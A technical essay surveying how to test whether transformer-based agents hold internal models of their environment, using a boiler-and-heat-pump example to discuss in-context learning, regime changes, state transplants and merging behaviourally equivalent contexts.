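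Other transformers have come much closer to optimal control, but under easier conditions. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) describes a single policy for many linear systems whose median cost was 0.022 per cent above the optimum on systems from training and 0.19 per cent above it on new ones. The policy in *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) had only noisy measurements. It was compared with LQG control, the standard method, which filters out the noise to estimate the state and then acts on the estimate. The policy's median cost was 0.4 per cent above that of LQG control on 15 familiar systems and 1.0 per cent above it on 13 new ones. In both studies, the researchers briefly retrained the policy for the new systems, so the adaptation took place in the weights and the results are weak evidence about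 in-context learning.

In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a model improves through trial and error recorded in its context. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on records of play on 250 maps of Frozen Lake, a grid game with holes. The model received only its tile number, moves and rewards, so it had to learn each map by playing. On 50 new maps of the same sizes, it reached the goal in about 10 per cent of early episodes, and Rentschler and Roberts report a 900 per cent improvement with experience. It improved less on maps larger than any in training.

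That improvement overstates how much the model learned. For the first 20 episodes, the researchers replaced many of the model's moves with random ones, starting with all of them and gradually reducing the share to zero. Fewer random moves would have improved the scores even if the model had learned nothing. The researchers also did not compare the model with a standard learning algorithm on the test maps. The model usually failed because it kept repeating a safe path and never found the goal, so it lacked the data it needed to learn.

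### Learning a rule or selecting one

A model can adapt to its context without learning anything new about the world's rules. If the weights already contain several sets of rules, the context may only need to indicate which set applies.

Suppose training covered boilers with cycles of 60 and 50 minutes, whose constants are 1 and 0.618, and the agent must then control a 45-minute boiler, whose constant is 0.347. A controller that can only select from the constants it learned in training will settle on 0.618 at best, which lets 27 per cent of the disturbance through, however long it runs. A controller that fits the constant can eliminate the error. A 55-minute boiler would be a poor test, because its constant is 0.831 and an equal blend of the two familiar constants gives 0.809. The test should use a new rule that the model could not get by blending old ones.

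In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found both abilities in the same small transformers. They used three kinds of sequence: rolls of biased dice, pairs of numbers related by a linear rule, and Markov chains, in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the previous symbol. Three common tasks made up 90 per cent of the training data, and many rare tasks made up the rest.

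For the common tasks, the residual stream held a weighted mixture of vectors, one for each task, and the weights shifted with the evidence much as Bayes's rule prescribes. For tasks absent from training, models trained on enough different tasks used nearly perpendicular directions, which encoded statistics of the context such as how often each symbol had appeared. Yan and colleagues removed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost:

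| Sequences | Task vectors removed: loss on common tasks | Task vectors removed: loss on new tasks | Other directions removed: loss on common tasks | Other directions removed: loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear rules | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss of more than 100 per cent means that the model did worse than it would have with no useful context. Removing random directions instead caused a loss of 3 per cent or less. This is strong evidence that selecting and learning used different parts of the representation, at least in these models. Twelve pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters showed a broadly similar separation, but the researchers only observed their activations, without intervening on them.

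Greater variety in training made learning more likely, apparently because the models saw too little of each task to memorise it and acquired a general method instead. The shift towards learning disappeared when Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per rare task constant, so the number of rare tasks did not itself cause the shift. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of variety, how widely the training tasks spread over the space of possible tasks. They found a similar transition from a specialised solution to one that worked for the whole space.

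An experimenter without access to the activations can compare the model's predictions with those of two ideal observers, one that considers only the training tasks and one that considers the whole task family. The comparison is informative only if the two observers' predictions clearly differ. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used such comparisons, together with attention patterns, on models trained with 8 to 1,024 Markov chains.

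However, the distinction between learning and selecting is relative. Least squares can find a linear rule that nobody has seen before, but it selects that rule from a fixed family of linear rules. The learned-frequency controller can handle any single boiler but fails against two with different frequencies, because its formula allows only one constant. What a transformer can learn in context likewise depends on the fitting procedure in its weights.

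### Changing the rules in mid-episode

The most useful test is to let the model adapt to one set of rules, change them without notice and measure how quickly its behaviour adjusts. A model may succeed in a constant environment only because its default behaviour suits that environment. If it recovers after a change, it is still using new evidence, and the course of the recovery shows how it treats old evidence.

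Suppose the boiler has run on an hourly cycle for $n$ readings, then switches to 50 minutes. The fixed-frequency controller lets 38 per cent of the disturbance through from then on. A controller that fits one constant by least squares to its whole log recovers slowly, because the old readings still count. After $m$ new readings, its estimate is wrong by about

$$0.382 \times \frac{n}{n+m}$$

so after ten hours on each cycle, 19 per cent of the disturbance still gets through. The three-value formula recovers within three readings, however long the log. Repeating the test with a short and a long history would therefore show whether the model averages over everything or discounts what is out of date.

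Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, ran this kind of test on prediction. They trained transformers on sequences of 40 states from a linear system whose matrix changed once, somewhere between steps 15 and 25. When the matrix changed at step 17 in the test, the prediction error jumped because the model was still applying the old rule, then took several more steps to fall. Throughout, the error closely followed that of an ideal Bayesian method that weights every possible time of change by the evidence. A transformer that received the time of the change in its position signals recovered faster and matched a least-squares method that used only data from the current system.

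In a similar test on linear regression, models without that information predicted slightly less accurately even before the change, because their predictions allowed for it. This shows how much the weights encoded about the change itself, which occurred exactly once in every training sequence, within a known range. The results don't show what the model would do if the rules changed twice or not at all.

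The best evidence about action comes from Rentschler and Roberts, who replaced the Frozen Lake map after 30 episodes without telling the model. Averaged over 50 runs, the model's rewards dropped and then rose almost to their previous level. Training had included a new map every 20 to 40 episodes, so the timing of the change was again familiar to the model. They write that the agent could "experiment" on the new map, but it is unclear whether the random moves resumed. If they did, part of the recovery has the same flaw as the original improvement.

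Old evidence can still be useful after a change. When the new regression rule was roughly the negative of the old one, Dudley and colleagues' informed model used the earlier data to predict the new rule. Old rules may also return. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) interleaved several linear systems in one context and gave each a label. The transformer used the label to recall a system when that system resumed, but continued the prediction with a separate mechanism that was largely independent of the labels. If the heat-pump agent recovered quickly when the hourly boiler returned, it might be recalling the earlier episode or fitting the constant afresh. Removing the earlier episode from its context would help show which.

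Neither Dudley and colleagues nor Rentschler and Roberts tracked an internal estimate through the change. For the boiler, an experimenter could decode $c$ at every reading and check whether it falls from 1 to 0.618 as fast as the actions adapt. If the actions recovered while the decoded value stayed at 1, that value would not be controlling them.

### Are the constants stored or recomputed?

The attention layer recalculates its result from the record at each token, but the result can also be updated incrementally. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a replacement layer that does this with recursive least squares, carrying its totals from one token to the next. This gives the same answer as refitting the whole record, so you can't tell from a network's outputs alone which method it uses.

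Dudley and colleagues' theoretical construction combines the two. Its first layer computes running totals at every position, which the model can use at a later token to fit a linear rule. To use only steps 18 to 25, for example, the model subtracts the total at step 17 from the total at step 25. The totals can stay in the cache, while the model computes the fitted rule and the likely time of the change at the token that makes the prediction. Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this, but did not show that their trained models do.

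The surrounding software sometimes determines whether the model can keep what it infers about the environment. Smith and colleagues' system gives the transformer a new prompt at each step, containing only the latest window of the record. With a 50-step window, the original unforced motion is no longer in the prompt after 1.25 seconds. The model must rederive anything it infers about the masses and the pole's length from the current window at each step. By contrast, the transformer in *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) has an encoder that converts the record into a set of vectors representing the system, and its other half uses those vectors to simulate future outputs. The vectors store the inferred constants, though only implicitly.

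Ordinary language models could use either, and there is little evidence about which they use. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments and found that it saved intermediate results in its memory tokens, then read them when choosing an action. The model therefore stored more than a raw record, but this doesn't establish that it updates a single running estimate of the rules. The editing test for belief states would also work here, applied to the estimate of $c$ instead of the belief.

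An agent can also store its estimate by writing "the cycle lasts 50 minutes" in its log. The model can then read the number at later tokens instead of fitting it again. But if the neighbour changes the boiler, the note will be wrong until the agent corrects it, and the model will have to choose between the note and the new readings.

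## Which location should a test for an internal model examine?

An agent that has written "the cycle lasts 50 minutes" in its log keeps the boiler's frequency in the text, the phase in its recent settings, and the procedure that combines them in its weights. A test that examined only one of these places would find only part of the internal model. A test could examine the weights, the residual stream, the cache, the text, an update rule together with merged states, or the whole agent, including any external notes.

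### Searching a single location

The main argument for a single location is practical. Researchers can search it for information, overwrite that information and watch what changes.

The weights are the most permanent candidate, so one search would apply to every later run. Finding the boiler's constant there would show that training had stored the rule this environment follows. However, the errors-only controller passes this test because it has the right constant, even though it loses the phase. The learned-frequency controller regulates perfectly but fails, because its weights contain no constant for the boiler.

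The residual stream is convenient to test because the newest token's vector stays the same size however long the text gets, and everything that affects the next token passes through it. If a decoder finds the boiler's phase there and editing the phase changes the action, the model computes and uses the phase at that token. But the agent with a sensor on the boiler would also pass this test, although it reads the phase from the sensor each time and remembers nothing.

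The cache carries computed results to later tokens, and an experimenter can edit it without changing the text. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) compared it with the residual stream in small models that reason for several steps in internal vectors before they write an answer. The researchers replaced activations at the last reasoning step with those from a different arithmetic problem. Replacing the cache scored 0.704 on their measure of transfer from the other problem, while replacing only the current residual vector scored 0.246. The vector mattered mainly one step earlier, presumably because it could still affect the cache then.

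A positive result for the cache shows that later tokens can get the information, but models may store information they seldom read. A test that required an internal model to map onto the raw cache would also reject the fixed-frequency controller, because that controller's cache never repeats.

Anyone can read the text, edit it without special tools, or give it to another model. If the boiler's phase can be worked out from the text, the agent has a sufficient record. But an untrained network given the same log would have the same record and would still choose settings unrelated to the boiler.

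### Why the theorem points to a pair

The theorem relates systems, and Baltieri and colleagues call it crucial to distinguish a system from its set of states. Suppose two controllers both store their last two settings, 0 and then −0.866. One applies the hourly boiler's rule and chooses −0.866 next. The other repeats its setting from two steps ago and chooses 0. Only the first controller models the boiler, but inspecting the stored numbers would not show this, because they are the same in both.

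Any criterion based on location has a further problem, because engineers can move information without changing behaviour. Suppose the operator distilled the note about the 50-minute cycle into the weights, and the agent still responded to every series of readings exactly as before. A search of the text would no longer find the information, though a search of the weights might. Whether the agent has an internal model shouldn't depend on where the information is stored. Merging behaviourally equivalent contexts gives the same result before and after the move.

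A positive result for the pair shows that the agent's tendencies to act change in step with the environment, following the agent's own rule. This result is hard to produce by grouping states cleverly, because the merging depends only on the agent's actions. Thobani's rock has no actions, so all its states merge into one. But a clock controller that happened to start in step with the boiler still gives a false positive.

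Nobody can overwrite a merged state directly, so a test should look for the internal model in the pair and intervene on the text or the cache.

### Notes outside the model

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes agents that keep written reflections in an external memory from one trial to the next while their weights stay fixed. Suppose the software restarts the heat-pump agent with an empty context after every reading, but gives it a file containing its last two settings and the length of the boiler's cycle. Only the file lasts, while the text and the cache are lost every ten minutes, so an agent that regulates perfectly would fail a test that examined the transformer alone.

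The argument for testing the whole agent is that the whole loop achieves regulation. In the theorem, the controller is everything except the environment and the plant, which would include the file. A positive result shows that the model is somewhere in the agent.

If an agent that controls a heat pump passes a test for an internal model, the result doesn't show that the agent's transformer contributes anything. The surrounding software might contain an ordinary adaptive controller that corrects each setting before it reaches the heat pump. The whole agent would then pass even if the transformer produced nonsense. To check for this, the tester can replace the transformer's output with a constant and see whether regulation continues.

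The best target is therefore the pair, defined for the whole agent. The tester can then intervene on individual parts to find out what each contributes.

### Fixing the boundary and the clock

To draw the agent's boundary, the tester can list everything that seems to be part of its state, stop the agent, save only the listed items and restart it from them. If its later actions differ from those of an uninterrupted run given the same readings, the list is missing something. If removing an item never changes the actions, that item isn't part of the state. This check follows from the definition of state, and software that reloads saved caches already relies on being able to resume from saved state in this way. If a tenant can also edit the agent's file, those edits count as an input.

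The clock should advance once per thermometer reading, because the boiler's rule is defined per reading. An agent might generate 500 tokens of reasoning between two readings, so the tester compares the two systems only at the readings. Layer steps are too short to use, since their vectors disappear before the boiler takes its next step.

### Finding the regime

The tester also has to find the states in which regulation has permanently succeeded, by starting the room at many temperatures and the boiler at many phases, then running the agent for a long time.

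Next, the tester disconnects the thermometer and supplies readings of zero error. If the agent is autonomous when the error is zero, as the theorem requires, its settings should keep following the boiler's cycle. Thobani similarly suggests that a genuine model may have to work at least partly offline. He thinks requiring complete detachment is too strict, because error feedback always reconnects a controller that goes off course.

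*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) comes close to this step, although it studies recurrent networks. The networks' internal states settled into closed loops that persisted across episodes, even though the environment was reset each time. After a disturbance to either the environment or the internal state, the network soon returned to its loop. But it may return to the wrong point on the loop. A heat-pump controller, for example, could resume a perfect hourly cycle half an hour out of phase and double the disturbance.

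### Merging contexts

The tester then merges contexts that produce equivalent behaviour. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* describes such relations between contexts in language models as continuous, distributed and implicit, so exact matches will be rare and in practice the tester needs a tolerance.

Matching probabilities within a tolerance doesn't produce proper groups. Suppose the setting "40 per cent" has probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 in three contexts, and the tolerance is 0.05. The second context matches the other two, but they don't match each other. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* therefore distinguishes similarity from true equivalence. Sorting probabilities into fixed bins gives a true equivalence, though it separates 0.549 from 0.551 if a boundary falls between them. Repeating the test with shifted bins would show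 whether the result depends on the boundaries.

The model can group contexts wrongly by separating equivalent ones or by merging ones that differ in ways that matter. A controller that doesn't use its context would merge all contexts, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only whether equivalent contexts are merged.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* measured both kinds of failure in its Othello models. The model trained on championship games was no better at merging than an untrained transformer. It recognised only 27 per cent of distinguishing continuations, compared with 14 per cent for the untrained transformer and 100 per cent for the model trained on synthetic games. So researchers have carried out this step on transformers that predict moves, but apparently not on one that regulates a disturbance.

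### Looking for a model map

With the groups in place, the tester looks for a map $\mu$ from the environment's states to the merged states and measures how far it breaks the commuting condition:

$$\varepsilon = \max_x \big|\,\mu(\mathrm{upd}_X(x)) - \mathrm{upd}_M(\mu(x))\,\big|$$

The bars stand for a distance between merged states, such as the largest difference between the actions they would lead to.

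A small error per step can accumulate. Suppose an agent's internal cycle advances by 61 degrees per reading while the boiler's advances by 60. After one step, the error is less than 2 per cent of the disturbance's size. After 60 steps, or ten hours, the agent is a full reading ahead, and its errors are as large as with the heat pump off. So the tester has to state both a tolerance and the number of steps it covers. The tester also has to disconnect the thermometer for this comparison, because ordinary feedback would correct the drift.

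The experiments on belief geometry took a related step for systems with inputs by decoding beliefs that update according to Bayes's rule. Their maps were fitted to activations in predictive models, whereas this test maps the environment onto groups defined by a controller's behaviour.

### Transplanting the state

To find out whether the matched state affects what the agent does, the experimenter copies it from one run into another. The experimenter should copy as little as possible and leave the rest of the recipient unchanged. Copying everything would make the recipient continue the donor's run whether or not the matched state affects behavior.

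If two runs of the fixed-frequency controller have boilers half an hour apart, their disturbances are equal and opposite. In one such pair, the recipient run's last two settings are 0 and −0.866, and the donor run's are 0 and 0.866. After the experimenter copies the donor's settings into the recipient's log, the recipient's next setting is 0.866, which is right for the donor's boiler but wrong for its own.

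The transplant's later effect depends on the readings the agent receives. In the donor's room, the error stays at zero. If the experimenter supplies readings of zero, the agent keeps cancelling the donor's boiler indefinitely. In the recipient's room, the next errors are 1.73 and −1.73, then zero, because the agent can work out the true phase from two readings. Someone who checked only after half an hour would wrongly conclude that the transplant had failed. A clock controller doesn't use the copied settings, so its actions don't change.

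A more demanding transplant should lead to an action that neither run would have produced. Suppose an agent has recorded the cycle length in a note, and the experimenter changes only that note, from 60 minutes to 50. If the last two disturbances were 0 and 0.866, the agent's next setting should change from −0.866 to −0.535. That change would show that the agent combines the new frequency with its old phase.

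*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) used this design to test how language models combine facts about people and objects. In 1,365 of 2,048 cases, the models' answer after a transplant was the one that followed from combining donor and recipient information. Without the transplant, they gave that answer by accident in 227 cases. In 1,920 cases, the output after the transplant matched what the same model produced when it read a text describing the combined situation.

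The researchers then traced the effect to the queries the models use to read the rest of their memory. Restoring the original queries undid every change, and inserting only the altered queries reproduced the full transplant in 2,044 cases. In *SCIT*, by contrast, copying the cached values was enough, and copying only the keys had no such effect. A test of only the queries or only the values would therefore have missed one of these effects.

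No published study appears to have carried out such a transplant on a transformer that regulates a disturbance.

### Varying the constants

The remaining step is to change one constant at a time, such as the boiler's frequency, the size of its swing or the heat pump's strength. If the agent adapts while its weights stay fixed, it must be getting the information it needs from the readings. If it recovers only after retraining, training had fixed that constant in the weights. Changing a constant may also make no difference, as when the fixed-frequency controller tolerated a heat pump that was 10 per cent too strong without having to represent its strength.

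Two of the transformer controllers described earlier cover parts of this step. The policy in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* relied on retraining for new systems, while the one Smith and colleagues trained worked with its weights fixed. But Smith and colleagues varied the constants of the cart and pole, which are the plant. The classical theorem requires a model of the disturbance's dynamics, so their success isn't evidence for an internal model in the theorem's sense. A closer test of the theorem would leave the cart and pole unchanged and add a periodic push whose frequency varied from run to run.

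### Controls

If every run starts in the same way, a transformer that only tracks elapsed time can appear to have an internal model. The tester should therefore start the boiler at random phases and put varying amounts of irrelevant text before the log, so that token positions don't reveal the time.

A second check is to compare the agent's states with an unrelated process. Suppose another building has its own hourly boiler, which the agent never senses. Within a single run, the boiler's six states also match the agent's six states perfectly, because both cycles have the same length. But no single map works across many runs with independent starting phases. If each phase is equally likely, a map fitted to one run will fit another by chance one time in six. Baltieri and colleagues discuss a related trivial case, in which a system consists of two parts that don't affect each other. Each part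 models the whole, but knowing one part reveals nothing about the other.

Transplants need their own controls, and Wu and Shomali ran several in their cache experiments. Copying the recipient's own entries back reproduced the original results exactly, so the copying itself did no damage. Entries from a donor with entirely different values cut the trained readers' accuracy to between 1 and 4 per cent. Wu and Shomali also tested an irrelevant line placed after the operation, which could attend to more of the text than the operation could. A reader given only that line was right in 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 61 to 69 per cent for the operation itself. This shows that the information was specific to the operation's entries and not spread through everything that followed.

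### How complex may the map be?

With a flexible enough map, researchers might find a model in any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a version of this for *causal abstraction*, the practice of matching a network's internal parts to the variables of a simpler algorithm. To test a match, researchers swap parts of the network's activations between two inputs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map makes the two match. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so that the map has all the information it needs.

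They also found such maps in practice. On a task in which a language model has to name the right person at the end of a sentence, networks with random weights passed the swap test 100 per cent of the time. So passing the test proves little if a powerful learned map determines what to swap.

Allowing only linear maps would reduce this risk, but the test would then miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to balance the two risks, but they found that a perfect match required simpler maps as training progressed. A tester can therefore fit maps of increasing complexity to both the trained network and an untrained copy. If the trained network reaches a match with a much simpler map, that is evidence that training organised the information.

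The problem affects the heat-pump test less, because the test groups contexts by the agent's actions and the experimenter can copy the last two settings without a learned map. The problem applies fully if the experimenter tries to locate the phase within the residual stream or the cache.

### Is the boundary only the observer's choice?

Virgo and colleagues interpret the model as belonging partly to the observer, so a critic could say that the tester finds whatever the chosen boundary allows.

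The restart check limits the choice of boundary, because a boundary that leaves out part of the state gives the wrong actions. The tester can also fix the boundary before seeing the results, then repeat the test with other boundaries. Virgo and colleagues suggest studying every possible division into agent and environment, or scoring the alternatives. For a heat pump, the person who asked for 20 °C has already set the goal.

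Choosing the disturbances is harder. Even a fixed setting passes the test when the draught never varies, so a positive result means little unless the tester states which disturbances the agent had to handle.

### What if the model samples its actions?

Software often draws tokens at random, so even a good agent will sometimes choose a poor setting and the error can't stay at exactly zero. Merging still works because it compares probabilities rather than individual draws. For transplants, the experimenter can use the same random draws in the edited and unedited runs, so any difference comes from the edit. The random number generator is then part of the saved state, but it is also a clock, since it advances with every draw and practically never repeats, so the experimenter should leave it out of the merged states.

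The theory handles randomness less well than the experiments do. Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend their theorem to random systems, although a version that records only which outcomes are possible would be straightforward. We would learn little about a language model from that version unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, because the model gives every token at least a tiny probability.

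### Do language agents ever reach a steady regime?

Many language agents perform a task once and stop, and others face environments that keep changing. The theorem doesn't apply if there is no regime in which regulation succeeds.

Some of these failures may come from training. Smith and colleagues counted a pole as stable if it stayed within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of upright and moved slowly enough at the end of the run. Their transformer's 86 per cent success rate on familiar systems depended on training examples with random disturbances near upright. Without those examples, the rate was only 5 per cent, because the training data didn't show how to recover from small errors. An agent that never settles may lack such examples.

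Even the successful runs don't establish the regime that the theorem requires. The model received the pole's true position at every step, and the researchers didn't test whether it could continue without new readings. An unstable pole would probably fall if the readings stopped. Virgo and colleagues' theorem is a better guide for agents that rely on such readings, since it allows the agent to keep observing. The tester would examine how the agent and the environment change together, including the effect of each reading, and could still use the transplant. A positive result would be evidence of a model that tracks the environment, but not of the self-running model in the internal model principle.
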